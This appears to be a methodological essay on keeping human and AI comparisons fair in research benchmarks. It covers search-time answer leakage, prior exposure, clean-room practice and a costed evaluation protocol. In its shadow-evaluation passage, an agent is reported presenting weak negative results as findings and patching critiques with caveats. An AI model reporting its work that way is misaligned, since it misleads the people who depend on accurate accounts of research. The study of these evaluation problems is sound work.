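Unlike PaperBench's rule, MLE-bench's rules put agents on equal terms with each other but not with the human contestants on the leaderboard, because Kaggle let those contestants build on shared notebooks.

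Both benchmarks restrict what candidates can do during the attempt because evaluators have records of it. Nobody has a log of everything an engineer has read, and outside evaluators rarely have access to a model's training data. Copying is also easiest during the attempt, when a candidate can paste in whole files. But a ban on looking things up favours candidates who already remember the relevant material.

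### Answers that agents find on the web

An agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers during the test even if its model never trained on them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied this with search agents on three benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a dataset with the correct answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%.

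Over a whole test, that is at most about 0.45 percentage points (0.03 × 15). Han and colleagues note that even one point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking one site may not be enough, since their further experiments suggest that answers can also leak from elsewhere.

These are question-answering tests, and the effect on research tasks could be larger, because a winner's write-up can affect the result of an entire Kaggle contest, while a leaked exam answer affects only one question. Chan and colleagues ask developers to report whether their agent had internet access and whether its prompts included any full or partial solutions. However, MLE-bench's public leaderboard has columns for running time, known leaks and available source code, but none for web access. It can therefore rank an agent that searched the web next to one that worked offline, and readers would have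 to check each agent's documentation to see which one had web access.

### How people keep a replication independent

Researchers held themselves to a stricter rule before anyone tested agents on replication. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, using only code he wrote himself and standard libraries. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%), generally counting a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims.

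Raff excluded a paper from the study if he had seen its source code before reproducing its results, because he was then no longer fully independent. He also excluded papers by his academic advisor, coworkers and close friends, since he might know how they wrote and worked or find it easier to ask them questions. Both exclusions concern what the researcher knew beforehand, which PaperBench's rule does not cover.

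Raff put no limit on reading the paper itself. He used the number of readings he needed as a measure of clarity, rating a paper "excellent" if he could implement its method after one reading and "low" if he needed six or more. He could also email the authors, and whether they replied was one of ten features significantly related to success. PaperBench instead gives everyone the same list of clarifications, which is fairer because nobody depends on getting a reply.

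The exclusion rule may have inflated Raff's success rate. If he tended to look at the code when he was stuck, the rule removed mostly difficult papers, and 63.5% overestimates how often independent replication succeeds. A benchmark could have the same problem if it dropped every human attempt in which the participant gave up and looked at the code. Counting those attempts as failures would avoid it.

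Software companies use a similar practice, called clean-room engineering, to build a compatible version of a competitor's program without infringing its copyright. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team writes a new program from that description. The company has to choose people for the second team who have never seen the original code, because forbidding them to open it while they work would not be enough. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used this method to write a replacement for the software that starts an IBM PC.

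By that standard, a language model may be a poor choice for the second team, because its developer may have trained it on the original. An engineer who used to work for the competitor would also be a poor choice.

### Asking baseliners what they have read

The cheapest improvement to current practice is a questionnaire asking baseliners whether they had heard of the paper, read it, seen its code or worked with its authors. Evaluators could then report scores separately for each level of exposure. Ten minutes of an expert's time would cost about $17 at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assume for an expert grader, compared with $4,800 for a 48-hour attempt.

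A questionnaire discloses differences in prior reading but doesn't remove them. The answers depend on memory, and dividing participants by their answers makes small samples smaller. PaperBench had three attempts at each paper, so if one participant had read it, evaluators would be comparing one score with two. They would also need separate evidence about what the model had read.

Reporting standards could routinely require developers to say what human participants had read beforehand and whether the model had trained on the test items, but the summary checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* does not yet include either question. Under that standard, a developer that reports a human baseline must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also say how it recruited and motivated them, how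 uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the AI system's. It should disclose likely sampling bias, for example if every expert came from the same research group.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* would do better to ask explicitly about baseliners' prior reading than to rely on developers to report unequal exposure as a difference between the human and AI tests. A developer that never asked its baseliners what they had read would have nothing to disclose. The standard doesn't yet cover research benchmarks, but it describes an extension to areas such as AI self-improvement as relatively straightforward.

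### Giving both sides the same library

Evaluators can also let people and agents use the same collection of sources. ResearchGym shows how to build one, although it has no human participants. Its agents can search the scientific literature and the web, and download models and datasets. Garikaparthi and colleagues limited the web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the five source papers, or about 32 per task, including code repositories, conference pages and copies of the papers. Evaluators who use this method have to find such addresses for every task.

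If people used the same filtered search as the model, neither could look up the withheld method, but the model might still reproduce it from its training, and a specialist might remember it. People also read more slowly, so an evaluator who wants the library to be equally useful to both may need to give people extra time.

A more radical version would put the solution in the library, so that nobody gains from having seen it before. Garikaparthi and colleagues did something similar in an experiment with agents. They gave their GPT-5 agent a short description of the main idea behind each withheld method, without code or settings. The effect varied greatly between tasks:

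| Task | Best of three ordinary runs | Run with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting materials-science text into units | 49% | 83% |
| Matching images with text | 96% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning with generated experience | 34% | 2% |

The figures are percentages of the source paper's result. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea, but its program never generated the experience it was supposed to learn from. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that poor implementation limited the agent more than a lack of ideas did.

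With so few runs and such variable scores, I would not rely on any single row, and a stronger agent could make better use of the hint. But the results suggest that giving everyone the main idea does not make a task trivial. Giving the idea may be acceptable in a replication task, though it defeats the purpose of a task that withholds the method.

### Using tasks newer than the training data

If a paper appeared after a model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned the paper's method from it. Building tasks from such papers takes a lot of work. Even after automatic filtering, Garikaparthi and colleagues assessed 90 papers by hand. They also put each withheld method back into its code to check that it still reproduced the published scores. Running the tasks is cheap by comparison, at $10 of model calls per attempt.

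Evaluators need to know when each new model's training data really ended. A paper may also have been online as a preprint for months before the conference. An agent with web access can find even the newest paper, so these tasks still need a list of blocked web addresses.

New tasks can also give humans the unfair advantage. If a task is based on a paper published last month, the model cannot have trained on that paper, but specialists recruited for the human baseline may have read it. Evaluators who choose new tasks to avoid ones the model has trained on should still ask the specialists what they have read.

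### Using unpublished research questions

The most reliable way to ensure that neither side has read the solution is to use a question whose answer nobody has published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a "shadow evaluation", using two papers that had been submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS but were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's main research question and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work.

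The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model calls, additional GPU credit and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The highest individual mark was 3 out of 4 for the first paper's originality.

The agent's initial ideas were similar to the authors'. It tested them on small hand-built or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget for model calls unspent. It also asked other AI tools for reviews, which raised many of the problems the authors later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper, although the research itself needed to change. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and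 different agent software produced similar failures.

These results are consistent with the concern that benchmarks with public solutions overstate what agents can do on open problems, but they do not isolate the effect of prior exposure. The research questions lacked the clear measure of success that a Kaggle contest provides, which could explain the agent's difficulty even if public solutions had never helped it on any benchmark. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better.

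Original authors know the problem far better than most reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the authors in the shadow evaluations knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Each review also takes days.

The comparison with people is also incomplete. The authors had worked on their questions for months, while the agent had six days, and no other researchers attempted the same questions under the same time limit. Recruiting some to do so would give evaluators a proper human baseline. The authors could then grade all the papers without being told which ones people wrote, although the writing style might reveal the source of some.

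### What each design leaves unequal

| Design | Main cost | What can remain unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask baseliners and report scores by exposure | A few minutes per person, but smaller groups to compare | What people and the model remember |
| Give both sides the same library | Finding and blocking sources for every task | Earlier reading, and reading speed |
| Use tasks newer than the training data | New tasks for each generation of models | Specialists may have read the new paper |
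| Use unpublished questions | Cooperation from authors and days of expert grading | Time and resources, unless new people attempt the same questions |

The designs work best together. A questionnaire is so easy to add that evaluators have no good reason to leave it out of any of the others. If they can add only one other design, I would choose new tasks over a shared library for measuring research ability, because a library cannot remove what a model already knows. A shared library is more useful for replication tasks, where candidates are supposed to have the paper anyway.

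### First attempts in ARC-AGI-3

Outside research benchmarks, evaluators can sometimes control much more tightly what people have seen beforehand. In ARC-AGI-3, people and AI systems must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive environments, somewhat like video games without instructions. The test measures efficiency by counting the actions a player needs. All human results come from first attempts at an environment, and the human baseline is the upper median of those attempts (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

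The developers also estimate the fewest actions that someone who already understood the environment would need. They compare this with the best first-run result, which combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level. If the best first-run result is 100 actions and a player who knew the environment could finish in 60, the other 40 went to exploring and learning the rules. The difference therefore also indicates how many actions prior exposure could save.

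The first-attempt rule keeps item-level exposure out of the human baseline, although people still differ in domain-level exposure. Someone who has played video games for years has more relevant experience than someone who hasn't. The rule is easy to check because the developers created the environments themselves. PaperBench's developers could not rule out item-level exposure this way because anyone could read the papers. A first-attempt rule also uses up participants, since each person has only one first attempt at an environment.

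### A protocol for one replication task

The following protocol combines several of these ideas for a single published paper whose code is online.

1. The paper's authors help write the grading rubric and a list of clarifications. They also run some new experiments with the same method, for instance on another dataset, and keep the results private until the test is over.
2. Evaluators show possible baseliners a list of ten papers and ask what they know about each. The list prevents anyone from guessing the target and preparing for it. Evaluators exclude people who have seen the target paper's code or worked closely with its authors, and choose six of the rest. People who have only read the paper can take part, but evaluators record this.
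3. Each baseliner gets eight hours to read the paper before the attempt begins. This removes most of the head start that earlier reading would give.
4. People and agents then have 48 hours with the same files, computing power and filtered web search. Evaluators record both sides' browsing and apply the same penalty for opening a forbidden page. People do not use AI assistants, which might have trained on the code.
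5. The developer states whether the model's training data included the paper or its code. If the developer doesn't know, evaluators report that.
6. Evaluators run the agent six times, grade the published and new experiments separately, and report the average of all attempts on both sides.

Suppose the results, as percentages of the available marks, are as follows:

| Candidate | Published experiments | New experiments | Difference |
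|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who had read the paper | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Three people who had not | 49 | 45 | 4 |
| Agent, six runs | 70 | 52 | 18 |

The people average 50 on the published experiments and 46 on the new ones. The agent therefore leads by 20 points on the published experiments but by only 6 on the new ones. The difference between those leads is

(70 − 52) − (50 − 46) = 14 points.

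Prior exposure to the code could explain the 14 points, and this would be more likely if the developer said the model had trained on it. But the new experiments might also be harder for agents for an unrelated reason, such as an awkward data format. The gain from exposure could also be larger than 14 points, since much of the original code would help with the new experiments too. Evaluators should therefore treat the 6-point lead as the better guide to ability, without claiming that exposure had no effect on it.

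The human attempts would be the main expense. At $100 an hour, six people working 56 hours each would cost $33,600. Starace and colleagues paid about $400 for a 12-hour run of o1 and $66 to grade it. If cost is proportional to run length, six 48-hour runs would cost $9,600, and grading all 12 submissions would add about $800. The total would be roughly $44,000, excluding the rubric and the authors' new experiments.

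Even at that price, one paper would not settle which side is better. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two averages of six attempts would have a standard error of

12 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 7 points.

A 6-point lead could then easily be due to chance, so evaluators would need to repeat the protocol with more papers before claiming that the agent replicates research better than people do.
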